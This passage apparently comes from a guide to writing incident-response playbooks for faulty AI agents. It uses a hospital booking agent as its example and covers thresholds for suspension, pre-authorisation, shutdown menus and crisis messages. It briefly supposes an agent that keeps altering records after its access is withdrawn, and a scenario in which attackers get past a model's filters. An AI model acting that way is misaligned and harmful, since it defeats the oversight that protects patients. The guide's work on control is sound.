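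In November 2026, Matthews reported in the Newsweek article *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* that the United States had drawn up plans for a Level 5, or "black", attack. The article followed a run of outages and cyber incidents that disrupted flights, banks and government systems, although officials had no evidence that anyone had coordinated the wider series. The plans are the December 2024 draft, on which public consultation closed in February 2025. CISA seems not to have issued a final version since. A black rating would bring in the right agencies but would not give them more staff. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* that CISA was reviewing its capabilities and rebuilding after staffing cuts.

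#### Who sets the level

A scale is only useful if different people would give the same incident the same grade. CISSM's *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), a policy brief from the University of Maryland, criticised the 2016 directive for providing no standard method of ranking incidents. Under the original plan, three federal centres assess severity jointly. Under the draft, the agencies in the Cyber Response Group decide by consensus, and the NSC decides if they disagree. This settles who makes the final decision, but the draft describes the schema as a qualitative baseline and allows for assessments to differ between sectors.

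CISA also has a numerical scoring system, which partly answers the complaint. According to Cyber Policy Portal's *Cyber Incident Classification*, the system scores each answer to a set of questions, gives each category a weight, and calculates a weighted average between 0 and 100. Suppose, with invented weights, that disruption counts for 50%, damage to data for 30% and difficulty of recovery for 20%. An incident that scores 60, 80 and 20 comes to 30 + 24 + 4 = 58. A second rater who expects a hard recovery and enters 80 instead of 20 gets 70. The two raters can see that their disagreement is about recovery. Under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, an agency that reports an incident receives a rating from this system within an hour.

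A threshold can also be too high. *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland*, a US Army War College article, studied three incidents. Two had nationwide effects but fell short of the "significant" threshold, and the article concludes that this greatly hampered coordination. Three cases can't show how often this happens, but they are a good reason to let someone convene the responders even when an incident falls below the official threshold.

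The health service needs only three levels. At level 1, the harm is confined to one hospital, and the duty officer and an engineer handle the incident. At level 2, the harm has reached many hospitals, and the duty officer brings in the director of operations, the supplier and every hospital's contact. At level 3, the service cannot stop the agent by its usual means, and the duty officer also calls the chief executive and the national cyber authority. If the extent of the harm is unknown, the officer starts at level 2, because it is easier to send people home than to call them in three hours late.

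### How sure to be before acting

The duty officer will rarely be certain that the agent is doing harm. Suppose that suspending its write access costs A, whether or not the alarm is real. If the alarm is real and nobody acts, the harm is L. Acting in time averts a share e of that harm. With p as the probability that the alarm is real, the two expected costs are:

Waiting: pL

Acting: A + p(1 − e)L

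Acting is cheaper when A + p(1 − e)L < pL. Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves A < peL, and so the service should act when

p > A/(eL).

Suppose a suspension costs £0.2 million in staff time and delayed appointments, and would avert 80% of a £5 million harm. Suspending has a lower expected cost than waiting when the probability of harm is above 0.2/(0.8 × 5) = 0.05, or 5%. At a probability of 10%, the expected cost is £0.5 million for waiting and £0.3 million for suspending. At 2%, it is £0.1 million for waiting and £0.22 million for suspending.

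The 5% threshold is low because a suspension costs little compared with the harm it prevents. Many managers would find it surprisingly low, since people tend to want proof before they interrupt a service. If shutting down the whole booking system costs £3 million and averts 95% of the harm, the threshold for a shutdown is 3/(0.95 × 5), or about 63%. The service would consider a shutdown only after a suspension had failed. By then the probability of a real incident would likely have passed 63%, because an agent that keeps changing records after losing its access is strong evidence of one.

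The officer shouldn't have to do this arithmetic during an incident. People under pressure are unlikely to tell a 4% chance from a 7% chance, and someone who dreads making the call can find a reason to choose the lower figure. Planners can do the arithmetic beforehand and turn the result into a trigger the officer can observe. If past logs suggest that one clerk's complaint points to a real fault one time in fifty, and complaints from two hospitals one time in four, then complaints from two hospitals should activate the playbook, but a single clerk's complaint should not. Those figures are invented, and a new agent would have no such history. Planners would then have to guess, but they could do so calmly and write down their reasons.

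The formula also leaves out the effect of false alarms on later responses. At exactly 5%, 19 out of 20 alarms are false. Twenty suspensions cost £4 million and avert £4 million of harm in the one real case, so the service breaks even on paper. But clinics may start ignoring the order to switch to telephone booking after the sixth false alarm, which lowers e for the real incident. The service can allow for this by counting lost trust as part of A, or by finding a cheaper first step, such as suspending the agent only at the two hospitals that complained.

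Irreversible harm is harder to include in the calculation. The service can restore an appointment, but it can't bring back a patient who died from the wrong drug, and a single figure for L treats these losses as interchangeable. It also doesn't show the spread of outcomes, since £5 million may be the average of many small incidents and one disaster. When the harm is permanent and the response is easy to undo, there is a good case for acting below the calculated threshold. There is a good case for holding off even above the threshold if the response itself would do lasting damage, as wiping a database would.

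### The cost of waiting for permission

Suppose the agent has done £50,000 of harm when the officer reads the log, and the harm doubles every two hours because other systems copy the altered records. An engineer is ready to suspend access but needs approval from the director of operations, who is on a flight, and then from the supplier. Getting both approvals takes six hours, during which the harm doubles three times, to £400,000. In general, a delay of t hours multiplies the harm by 2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time in hours. If approval had taken 20 minutes, the harm would have grown by roughly 12%, to about £56,000.

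Harm can also grow at a steady rate instead of doubling. If the agent alters 100 records an hour and nothing copies them, a six-hour wait adds 600 altered records. Even harm that doubles stops growing when the agent runs out of records. Planners therefore need to know how the harm would spread before they decide how long an approval may take.

Delay also raises the threshold for acting. If six hours of waiting reduce the share of harm that a suspension can avert from 80% to 20%, the threshold rises from 5% to 0.2/(0.2 × 5), or 20%. A suspension that was clearly worthwhile at seven o'clock may no longer be worthwhile at one. Time spent collecting evidence has the same effect, so the officer should keep looking only if the evidence is likely to arrive while there is still time to act.

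### Permission in advance

Pre-authorisation removes most of this delay, because the director gives permission before the event. In the health service, for example, the engineer on duty might be allowed to suspend the agent's write access for up to four hours without asking anyone, once the trigger's conditions hold. The engineer would have to inform the director at once and record the time and reason. Only the director could extend the suspension or shut down the booking system.

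The director may still be on a flight when the four hours run out. SC Media recommends giving every escalation a time limit and a fallback, so that authority passes to another named role if the person in charge doesn't respond in time. Whoever holds that role must know in advance that they will be responsible for the decision and the risk that remains after it. Deputies who learn this during the incident tend to go looking for the director. If the director and the deputy each get 20 minutes to respond, the longest wait is 40 minutes, which multiplies the harm in the example by about 1.26 instead of eight.

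Granting permission quickly gives impostors an opening, since a caller who sounds like the director could order the engineer to restore the agent's access. SC Media warns that a familiar voice or face no longer proves who is calling, and recommends confirming high-consequence requests through a separate trusted channel. For example, the engineer could call back on a number from the printed contact list. This check matters more for an order to restore access than for an order to suspend it, because wrongly suspending access does much less harm than wrongly restoring it.

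The playbook should state that the four-hour limit ends the engineer's authority and passes the decision to the director or deputy, but does not end the suspension. If the suspension also expired, a faulty agent would regain access whenever neither of them could be reached.

US law has a comparable limit on a much larger scale. Under the Cyber Response and Recovery Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security can declare a significant incident, which opens a special fund, if other resources are likely to be insufficient. According to CISA's draft, the declaration ends after 120 days unless the Secretary renews it or ends it sooner. That limit may be tolerable for a power to spend money, but it would be very long for a power to switch off other people's systems. Separately, whenever the government has formed a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, the chair of the Cyber Response Group must order a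 review of that group's performance, with a report within 30 days. Agencies must then amend their plans where necessary.

#### The risk of misuse

Powers that people can use quickly, without asking permission, are easy to abuse. An engineer might suspend the agent to settle a dispute with the supplier. Abuse can do more harm when a government holds the power. A minister with standing permission to shut down AI systems in an emergency could declare one to silence a critic's service or favour a friendly company, and then keep renewing it. Mengesha and colleagues list concentration of power as one of four classes of AI crisis, and a badly drafted emergency power could help cause a crisis of that kind.

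The usual safeguards are a narrow list of permitted actions, an expiry date, renewal by someone other than the person who acted, a record that nobody can edit, and a review with a deadline. A precise trigger is also a safeguard, because a reviewer can check whether the log contained ten unexplained changes but can rarely prove that an official was wrong to sense a "serious risk".

Most of these safeguards work only afterwards, and some depend on the goodwill of the people they are supposed to restrain. A review, for example, does little to restrain a government that controls the reviewer. The risk of misuse therefore matters when deciding which powers to grant in advance. Suspending one agent's access for four hours is easy to undo and hard to exploit, so an engineer can have that power. The power to shut down a national service or a company should stay with a few senior people, each with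 a deputy, even though this is slower. Where delaying even these large actions would be disastrous, two officials from separate bodies could hold the power jointly. They would be slower than one person but much faster than a committee.

Reviews should also examine occasions when nobody acted. With a 5% threshold, most suspensions of the agent will turn out to have been unnecessary, even when engineers follow the playbook perfectly. If reviewers criticise every false alarm and never look at cases where someone should have acted but didn't, engineers will learn to wait for proof instead of using their pre-authorisation. The playbook should state that staff who act on the trigger in good faith will face no penalty.

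### Agreeing on thresholds with others

The health service and its supplier can look at the same log and reasonably disagree about what to do. For the supplier, a suspension might cost £1 million in lost fees and alarmed customers, while its own share of the harm might be £2 million in compensation. If a suspension averts 80% of that harm, the supplier's threshold is 1/(0.8 × 2), or 62.5%, compared with 5% for the health service. At a 30% probability of harm, suspending therefore makes sense for the service but not for the supplier. More evidence may not resolve the disagreement, because they stand to lose different amounts. They can settle it in the contract, for example by giving the service the right to suspend on its own threshold and the supplier some compensation for false alarms.

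States have this problem too, and their grading scales differ. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses six categories, in which category 1 is a national emergency, while level 1 on the American scale is an incident unlikely to matter much. A separate British body, the Cyber Monitoring Centre, ranks incidents from 1 to 5, with 5 as the worst, according to IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025). A message that gives only the number 1 could therefore start a national emergency response or none at all. Only the NCSC and law enforcement may assign an NCSC category, according to the NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents*. The NCSC leads the response to a category 3 incident, while category 6, such as the hacking of one individual, normally goes to local police, according to ITPro's *NCSC unveils new cyber attack classification system*.

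A conversion table would align the numbering, but the scales would still use different criteria. The Cyber Monitoring Centre considers financial impact and the size of the affected population. France's levels correspond roughly to the American ones, but according to Cyber Policy Portal, France also assesses whether an incident amounts to an armed attack under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which covers self-defence. A government may hesitate to adopt a rating that could imply a right to use force, even if it agrees about the damage.

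Published criteria for international AI incidents are scarcer. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed degrees of loss of control. Mehta describes a scheme in which each country would have a coordinator to judge reports by how far the harm could reach, whether a compromise is confirmed or only possible, and whether similar signs have appeared at other companies. The coordinator would pass each report to specialists who already have playbooks, and the American version would refer extreme cases to the National Security Council. Countries would share a reporting format and recognise one another's arrangements, much as national bank supervisors apply common standards without a world regulator.

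For the reach of the harm, Mehta proposes a score called Effective Compute-at-Risk:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model, adjusted for how effective that computing power was. A here is the model's autonomy, not the cost of acting as it was above, and R is the model's reach into other systems and users. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous system in the industry for A and the most widely deployed one for R.

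Two careful raters could still give the same model very different scores. If one rates it 0.5 for autonomy and 0.2 for reach, its score is 0.10C. If the other rates it 0.7 and 0.4, its score is 0.28C, nearly three times as high. Mehta treats the scores as estimates and would attach confidence intervals to the factors. A fixed international threshold would have another problem, because A and R are relative to the leading systems. A model's score could fall because a rival had released something more autonomous, even though the model was as dangerous as before.

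The scheme is a proposed voluntary pilot. Neither of the American agencies that Mehta suggests as coordinators can currently compel companies to report AI incidents or enforce a response. Legal reporting duties are also unsettled. A 72-hour rule for critical infrastructure was still under White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

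Governments should find it easier to agree on when to tell one another about an incident than on when to act. If a warning costs £500 in staff time and would avert 5% of a £5 million loss, it is worth sending whenever the probability of that loss is above 0.2% (£500/£250,000). In practice the probability would need to be higher, because warnings can also expose trade secrets or embarrass the sender. Mehta's reporting format is meant to standardise what companies report without requiring them to disclose trade secrets. Governments could also agree to pass on observations without a severity rating, such as "the agent went on changing records 30 minutes after we withdrew its access", and let each recipient apply its own threshold for acting.

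## Writing the response options

Once the trigger's conditions are met, the duty officer needs a short list of possible actions, which planners call a menu. An engineer could probably explain in an afternoon how to cut off the booking agent, but it takes longer to learn how that would affect others, such as a kidney unit that relies on the agent to rearrange dialysis sessions.

For this reason, engineers shouldn't draft the response options alone. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for companies that develop AI models, recommends a response team drawn from IT, cybersecurity, AI development, legal, communications and the relevant business units, along with outside experts. It also recommends that developers prepare with partners that hold a copy of the model and with the firms whose computers run it, because those firms may be able to help shut it down.

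The health service needs an engineer, a contract lawyer, a press officer, a doctor and a booking clerk. The clerk may be the most useful, since clerks know what clinics do when the system fails. The supplier should also attend, to explain how the agent works and how long each action would take. But the supplier loses fees whenever the agent is off, so the service should rank the options itself.

### What each entry holds

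Every option gets an entry with the same eight items, so that a tired person can compare two options quickly:

- Action: what people will do, and to which system.
- Legal basis: the law, contract clause or standing permission that allows it.
- Owner: who orders the action and who carries it out, with a deputy for each.
- Time to take effect: how long it takes from the order until the harm stops.
- Cost: what the organisation will pay in money and staff time.
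- Side effects: who else will suffer, and how soon.
- Reversal: how to undo the action, who approves that, and how long it takes.
- If it fails: how people will notice, and what they should do next.

Drafters usually write the first item well and rush the rest. If they can't complete an item, they should leave it visibly blank so that someone fills it in before an incident.

### Flexible deterrent options

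American military planners have long prepared lists of limited actions for crises in which a hostile state might attack. These actions, called flexible deterrent options, are intended to make the other side reconsider before fighting starts. US joint planning doctrine groups them under four instruments of national power: diplomatic, informational, military and economic. A president might withdraw embassy staff, publicise evidence that the other state has broken international law, raise the alert level of forces in the region or freeze assets.

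A menu of response options is meant to keep leaders from doing too much too soon or too little too late. Without one, they might have few choices between a stern statement and a war plan. A menu also lets them combine small options, for example by freezing assets on the same day a ship sails.

Sorting options by instrument helps civilian planners as well, because it reminds them that some useful actions aren't technical. The health service could send every ward a message telling staff to ask patients about allergies before prescribing. This would prevent some of the worst harm with very little effort, though it wouldn't stop the agent.

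The military model is less helpful on timing. Pausing between deterrent steps gives an opponent time to reconsider and back down, but a faulty update can't be deterred and can keep altering records during the pause. Responders should therefore be free to go straight to a severe option when the evidence justifies it.

### The "Break the Glass" memo

In February 2008, as losses on American mortgages spread through the financial system, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked his staff to explore options with the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), who worked on the response at the Treasury, describe the resulting memo, the "Break the Glass" Bank Recapitalization Plan, in *Bank Capital, Phase 1*. In April, Paulson and the two advisers who had written it, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, took it to Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman. According to Bank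 Director's *Break the Glass*, the name referred to a fire alarm kept behind glass for emergencies.

The memo contained four main options:

1. Buy assets from banks that the banks could not easily sell, mostly ones tied to mortgages.
2. Guarantee or insure mortgages.
3. Have the Federal Housing Administration refinance individual mortgages.
4. Buy ownership stakes in banks.

Paulson preferred the first option, at a scale of $500 billion. Private firms would manage the assets, and taxpayers would bear the risk and receive any returns. He disliked the fourth because he opposed anything resembling nationalisation and feared that banks under government ownership would struggle to become profitable and private again.

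The Treasury had neither the money nor the legal authority for such a programme. Officials could not imagine a divided Congress granting it, and they feared that a refusal might cause the collapse they wanted to prevent. In *The Financial Crisis*, Swagel (2009) also names missing authority, a reluctant Congress and the need for speed as severe constraints on the government's response.

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September. Three days later the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets. The House of Representatives rejected the bill by 228 votes to 205, and the S&P 500 share index fell 8.8% that day. Congress passed a revised bill on 3 October.

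By then the plan was already changing. Bernanke and several Treasury officials had told Paulson that the government would probably have to put capital into banks, and Paulson had told President Bush the same. The new law left room for this because it covered mortgage assets and "any other financial instrument" whose purchase the Secretary, after consulting the Federal Reserve's chairman, considered necessary for financial stability.

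Officials soon concluded that buying assets would take too long. There were more than 20,000 mortgage-backed securities, each with its own pool of loans. The Treasury's advisers did not expect to hold test auctions for even a few hundred million dollars of assets before December, and banks held an estimated $2 trillion of distressed assets. Even successful auctions might have made matters worse by setting prices that implied larger losses than investors expected.

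The Treasury therefore turned to the option that Paulson had resisted and set aside $250 billion for it. It presented the plan to the banks on 13 October, ten days after the law passed. Jester and colleagues argue that a dollar of new capital lets a bank lend $8 to $12, while a dollar spent on assets buys only a dollar of assets. By that reckoning, $250 billion would let banks lend $2 trillion to $3 trillion, although they did not have to lend that much.

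Officials still had to design most of the programme in those ten days. They had no power to force a bank to take part, so they made the terms attractive. The government took shares, usually non-voting, that paid a dividend of 5% for five years and 9% after that. Healthy banks could join, so that taking the money would not mark a bank as weak. An early version would have matched whatever a bank raised privately, but officials dropped it because even the strongest banks could hardly raise money.

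The memo's preferred option fell through, but the memo also listed the option that replaced it, so it would be unfair to call the memo a failure. If someone had worked out how long auctions would take to set up, the Treasury might have found the problem with them in April. The episode is also a good reason to prepare options that decision-makers dislike.

The law's broad wording let the government change course quickly, but it also gave the Treasury wide discretion, which it used later that year to invest in the car industry. Jester and colleagues consider the bank programme largely successful and report an overall profit for taxpayers. However, they helped design the programme, and one case can't show how the Treasury would have done without the memo.

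### A menu for AI systems

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues wrote an early list of 20 response options for AI developers, grouped into five categories. They call these options "deployment corrections", meaning restrictions that a developer places on a model after release.

| Category | Examples | A problem it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block certain people; admit only an approved list | Misuse by people whom the developer can identify |
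| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour, users or applications | Harm that grows with volume, such as mass disinformation |
| Limits on features | Filter outputs; stop the model from setting its own sub-goals | Dangerous biological designs; unwanted autonomy |
| Limits on uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications; cut off tools such as web browsing | A model that is unreliable in critical settings |
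| Shutdown | Withdraw the model; cut the power; delete it; bar its return until an independent review | Harm that narrower limits cannot contain |

The categories are ordered only roughly from mild to severe. For example, if a user is a hospital, blocking that one user can do more harm than filtering everyone's outputs.

Developers can combine options. In one fictional scenario, a company raises its hourly prompt limit, and users begin to build agents that can work for long periods. Hostile groups then use such agents to destabilise a small country's government and hunt for American chip makers' secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers in safety-critical work, such as emergency services. It needs several months to identify the attackers and add protections before it can lift the limit again, so even a fairly mild correction can last a long time.

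One option on the menu is to remove a dangerous capability through further training, but O'Brien and colleagues note that training on human feedback only steers a model away from dangerous outputs and leaves the underlying ability in place. All the options also depend on the developer controlling access to the model, so they are of little use once people have downloaded it and can run it on their own computers.

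Later work has mostly added supporting material to the menu of response options. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) treats deployment corrections as one of several layers of defence and stresses that they depend on preset thresholds and continuous monitoring, both of which the 2023 framework had already called for. Mengesha and colleagues added a score for the harm a response itself causes. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has written playbooks for particular attacks on AI systems, and the American agencies' key practices of 2026 cover incidents during training, before there are customers whose access could be blocked.

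The 2023 menu doesn't cover agents well enough. It is mainly written for models that people send questions to, and its limits on tools and autonomy come closest to what an agent requires. But an agent's passwords and keys for other systems can keep working after someone has restricted the model. A menu for agents should include cancelling all of these passwords and keys, which is possible only if someone has kept a list of them.

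### When people depend on the system

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because it wrote toxic messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it invented facts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. Shutting down a model that hospitals and banks have built into their own software could break those products, cause large economic losses or even lead to deaths. The developer could also lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Developers therefore have more reason to avoid shutting down a model as more people come to rely on it.

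The usual answer is a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or a person with a telephone. O'Brien and colleagues want developers and safety-critical customers to plan fallbacks together and write them into contracts. They also suggest keeping access open for a list of approved customers while cutting off everyone else.

Another of their scenarios shows how such exemptions can be risky. Attackers use a leaked model to get past the filters on a company's more capable model, which then gives out dangerous biological information. The company considers keeping its approved customers connected but decides against it because the attackers might break into those customers' accounts. An exemption makes sense when the people causing harm are known and have their own accounts, but it is much harder to justify when they might take over someone else's.

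A fallback also needs enough capacity. Suppose the booking agent handles 5,000 bookings an hour, and clerks can take 1,500 by telephone. A four-hour suspension leaves 14,000 people without a booking. If the agent can then handle 2,000 an hour beyond normal demand, it needs seven hours to catch up. After three eight-hour days, the backlog would be 84,000 and take 42 working hours to clear, or just over five days. An engineer can reverse the suspension in minutes, but the backlog will delay patients for much longer. The playbook should therefore reserve some telephone lines for urgent referrals.

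The health service may also depend on a company it has never dealt with. If the supplier built its agent on another developer's model, that developer could withdraw the model and halt bookings everywhere. The developer would warn the supplier, which is its customer, but the hospitals might hear nothing. The service should ask which model the agent uses and require the supplier to pass on any warning at once.

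### Three entries for the health service

The figures and contract terms in these entries are invented. Under all three options, the engineer first protects the last clean backup so that the nightly copy can't overwrite it. The duty officer also sends the allergy message to the wards, because stopping the agent doesn't correct the records it has already altered.

| Item | Suspend the agent at the hospitals that reported changes | Suspend the agent at every hospital | Shut down the booking system |
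|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Withdraw the agent's write access at those hospitals; clerks there book by telephone | Withdraw the agent's write access everywhere; all clinics book by telephone | Copy the logs and the computers' memory, then disconnect the system; clinics work from printed lists |
| Legal basis | Contract clause that lets the service suspend the agent on its own threshold | The same clause, with the director's standing permission for up to four hours | The service's authority over its own system, which the board has delegated to the director |
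| Owner | Duty officer orders; duty engineer acts | Duty engineer acts and informs the director; the director or deputy decides on any extension | Director or deputy orders; two engineers act |
| Time to take effect | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Cost | £20,000 | £200,000 | £3 million |
| Side effects | Queues at those hospitals; some half-finished file merges | Queues everywhere; some half-finished file merges; a person behind the changes may realise that staff have noticed | Missed appointments, including for patients whose records are sound |
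| Reversal | Supplier explains the fault; clerks check a sample of records; the director approves; about 2 hours | The same, with a sample from every hospital; about 6 hours | Engineers restore the clean backup and clerks enter the paper bookings; about 2 days |
| If it fails | If changes appear elsewhere, or continue after 15 minutes, suspend the agent everywhere | If changes continue after 15 minutes, cancel all the agent's keys and ask the director for a shutdown | Disconnect the patient records too, use paper notes and ask the national cyber authority for help |

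The duty officer can use the first option before the trigger's conditions hold.

It is not enough to compare each option with waiting, because a milder option might do nearly as well as a severe one. Suppose the milder option costs A₁ and averts a share e₁ of the harm L, while the more severe one costs A₂ and averts e₂. With p as the probability that the alarm is real, the severe option has the lower expected cost when

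A₂ + p(1 − e₂)L < A₁ + p(1 − e₁)L,

which rearranges to

p > (A₂ − A₁)/((e₂ − e₁)L).

Suppose a local suspension would avert 20% of a £5 million harm, a full suspension 80% and a shutdown 95%. A local suspension is better than waiting when the probability of a real fault is above 0.02/(0.2 × 5), or 2%. A full suspension is better than a local one above 0.18/(0.6 × 5), or 6%. In the earlier example, one clerk's complaint pointed to a real fault one time in fifty, which is right at the 2% threshold for a local suspension.

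For a shutdown compared with a full suspension, the formula gives a threshold of 2.8/(0.15 × 5), or 373%. A probability can't exceed 100%, so on these figures a shutdown is never the better choice while a suspension would work. The earlier threshold of 63% applies only once a suspension has failed.

### Messages

The UK's Government Communication Service advises departments on writing to the public in an emergency. Its *Crisis Comms Planning Guide* divides a communications plan into four parts, abbreviated as STOP: Strategy (aims and audiences), Tactics (messages and contact lists), Organisation (roles and chain of command) and People (staffing, training and welfare). Its most useful advice for a playbook is to write and approve "holding lines" beforehand, so that an organisation can say something accurate before it knows much.

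The guide structures messages according to a framework named after John Krebs, a former head of the Food Standards Agency. A message should cover what is known, what is not yet known, what the government is doing, what people should do and when they will hear more. The health service could prepare this:

> We have found unrequested changes in some patients' records. We do not yet know how many records this affects or why it happened. We have stopped the booking system from making automatic changes and are checking records. Please come to your appointment as usual, and tell staff about any allergies even if you have told them before. We will publish an update at [time]. Some of these details may change.

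The draft doesn't say that no patient has come to harm, because nobody can approve that claim in advance. GCS also warns against withholding information to prevent panic. When officials think people are panicking, those people are usually trying sensibly to meet their needs, and a patient with a penicillin allergy needs to know about the altered records.

The guide has separate lists for the first hour, day and week. In the first hour, staff verify the facts, alert senior managers, issue the holding line and start monitoring the news. They also pause unrelated announcements, which is easy to forget. A post promoting online booking, for example, would be unwelcome during a crisis.

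### Length and layout

CISA's two 2021 playbooks for federal agencies are good examples of finished playbooks. The incident playbook follows the phases of NIST's 2012 life cycle. Its containment section lists actions such as isolating affected systems, blocking hostile traffic and changing administrators' passwords. For each action, responders are to consider how it would affect the agency's work, how long it would last, how completely it would contain the attack and what would happen to the evidence. The vulnerability playbook covers how to handle a software flaw, from identification through evaluation and remediation to reporting.

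These considerations cover much of what an option entry needs. But CISA wrote the playbooks for every civilian agency, so it couldn't name the owner of each action or estimate what an outage would cost. An agency that adopts them without adding those details will have a sound procedure but won't know whom to call during an incident.

Length is another difficulty. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) cites CISA's document as an example of playbooks that often run to more than 40 pages, many of them on general security principles and other matters not directly relevant to the response. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (Sleeba C and Nath, 2026), a survey of tools for police officers who arrive first at a cybercrime, argues that even structured playbooks and detailed flowcharts can overload people without technical training. It also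 notes that playbooks tend to assume that logs and other evidence exist, when many organisations don't keep them.

The health service can put the trigger, the phone numbers and the names of the three options on the first page, then give each option its own page. Background and reasons can go at the back for reviewers. The service should also keep printed copies in case the network is down.

A playbook should also resolve conflicting advice. Some public guidance says to switch off a computer at once when ransomware (malicious software that encrypts files and demands payment) may be spreading, while other guidance says to disconnect it from the network first. Sleeba C and Nath warn that switching off destroys the contents of the computer's memory, possibly including the keys that would unlock the files. An officer can't resolve this conflict in the middle of an attack, so the playbook should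 give one instruction.

#### Playbooks that software can read

CACAO, short for Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations, is a standard format for playbooks that both people and software can read. The standards body OASIS published version 2.0 in 2023. According to Sleeba C and Nath, a CACAO playbook contains:

- metadata, which describes the playbook itself;
- workflow steps, which set out the order and logic of the actions;
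- commands that people or software can carry out;
- targets, which process and execute the commands;
- markings that govern who may see or share the playbook;
- extensions for extra functions.

In the health service's playbook, one step might contain the command to withdraw the agent's write access, with the records system's access controls as the target. The workflow would then move to checking the log if the command succeeded, or to cancelling the agent's keys and alerting the director if it failed. Another hospital group with the same supplier could reuse the file after changing the targets.

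Converting an old playbook takes a lot of time, however, and the planners must decide which steps to leave to people. Staff may later improve the automated version and forget to update the printed one, so engineers and the software follow different procedures. The format also helps mainly with technical steps. It can include a command to suspend an agent, but someone still has to judge whether the alarm is real.

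### Drafting with language models

GCS used Assist, its own AI tool for government communicators, to prepare crisis communications plans. GCS's *STOP Framework*, a case study, reports that Assist helped devise the template and wrote first drafts for departments. The team then used it to evaluate the plans departments submitted, find what they had in common and recommend improvements. People reviewed all its outputs. GCS trained 45 staff from 17 departments and estimates that this saved 150 hours of work, or about three hours and twenty minutes per person.

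This is a plausible saving for a first draft, but it is GCS's own estimate, and the case study gives no error rate. Using the same tool to draft and evaluate plans is also a weakness. If Assist tends to leave out night-time contacts when it writes a plan, it may well fail to notice that they are missing when it checks one. A reviewer with a list of the eight items would check the plan more independently.

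Hammar and colleagues go further and generate a plan during the incident. Their plans typically run to two or three pages and refer to specific machines in the logs. In one example, the steps are to disconnect an infected server, search for other infections, copy the disk as evidence, wipe the server, upgrade the operating systems and restore the data from a backup.

At each stage, a language model proposes three possible next actions and predicts how much time would remain after each. If the predictions agree closely, the system chooses the action with the shortest predicted time. If they don't, it holds back and asks for feedback from an expert or from a test on a copy of the network, and then tries again. It measures agreement with this formula:

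λ = exp(−(β/N) Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)²)

N is the number of proposed actions, Tᵢ is the predicted time after action i, T̄ is the average prediction, and β controls how much disagreement between the predictions lowers the score, λ. With β = 0.9, predictions of 10, 12 and 11 give λ = exp(−0.9 × 2/3), or about 0.55. The experiments required a score above 0.9, so even these similar predictions would have triggered a request for help.

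The team set this threshold using 100 sets of proposals in which the model would have chosen a "hallucinated" action, meaning one that does not shorten the recovery. At 0.9, the system should let through at most 5% of such choices. The guarantee holds only if new incidents resemble those in the 100 sets. Even then, three predictions can agree and all be wrong.

The team tested the system on 25 incidents from four public collections of attack data. It needed 12.02 actions on average to recover, about 26% fewer than the 16.21 needed by the best of three larger models from 2025. The average rate of hallucinated actions was 2% but rose to 6% when the team removed the system's ability to hold back. The system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary.

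An error rate of 2% per action is low, but the risk adds up over a whole plan. If errors were independent, a plan of 12 actions would have about a 22% chance (1 − 0.98¹²) of containing at least one bad step. At an error rate of 6%, the chance would be about 52%. Some bad steps only waste time, but others could switch off a healthy system, so a person should read the plan before anyone carries it out.

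The experiment compared the system with other language models, so it doesn't show that generated plans work better than people with a playbook. It counted actions instead of hours, and a plan with fewer actions isn't always faster. All the incidents were attacks, so the results may not apply to a faulty update.

The wording of a question can also change a model's advice. Sleeba C and Nath show five answers from DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to differently worded questions about switching off a computer that might have ransomware. Three answers recommended switching it off. The other two advised against doing so at once, which was the correct advice for preserving evidence. These five answers are illustrative and don't give a general error rate, but a frightened officer wouldn't think to ask the question twice. The survey favours systems that look up passages in a chosen set of documents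 before they answer, although these can still retrieve the wrong passage.

Hammar and colleagues describe their generated plans as a complement to playbooks, which seems about right. A model can read the logs and suggest which server to disconnect first, but it can't give the engineer permission to do so or renegotiate the supplier's contract during the incident. The health service could have people settle an option's legal basis, owner and fallback in advance, and let a model draft the technical steps, during the incident if necessary.

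## Checking and exercising a playbook before an event

The health service now has a draft playbook with a trigger, three response options and a message for patients. The draft might contain a mistake, such as an old telephone number for the supplier. Even if every line is correct, the playbook might require more work than the night shift can finish in time.

Verification checks that a playbook is correct and complete as a document. Validation checks that the people who will use it can carry it out and that it has the intended effect. Verification should come first because it takes less effort and can catch simple errors, such as a wrong telephone number, before a dozen people gather for an exercise.

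### How nuclear plants check emergency procedures

After Three Mile Island, the NRC needed a way to judge procedures that most operators would never use for real. Its 1982 guidelines, known as NUREG-0899, set out what a plant should establish about each emergency procedure:

- It agrees with the engineering analysis behind it.
- It follows the plant's own guide for writers, so that all procedures look and read alike.
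- The controls and gauges it names exist, with the same labels and units as in the control room.
- Operators can follow it without confusion, delay or error.
- It suits the smallest crew that may be on shift, and that crew's training.
- Operators who follow it bring the accident under control.

A reviewer with the right documents can check the procedure's analysis and wording, and a visit to the control room is enough to check the labels. Operators have to try using the procedure to check the other points.

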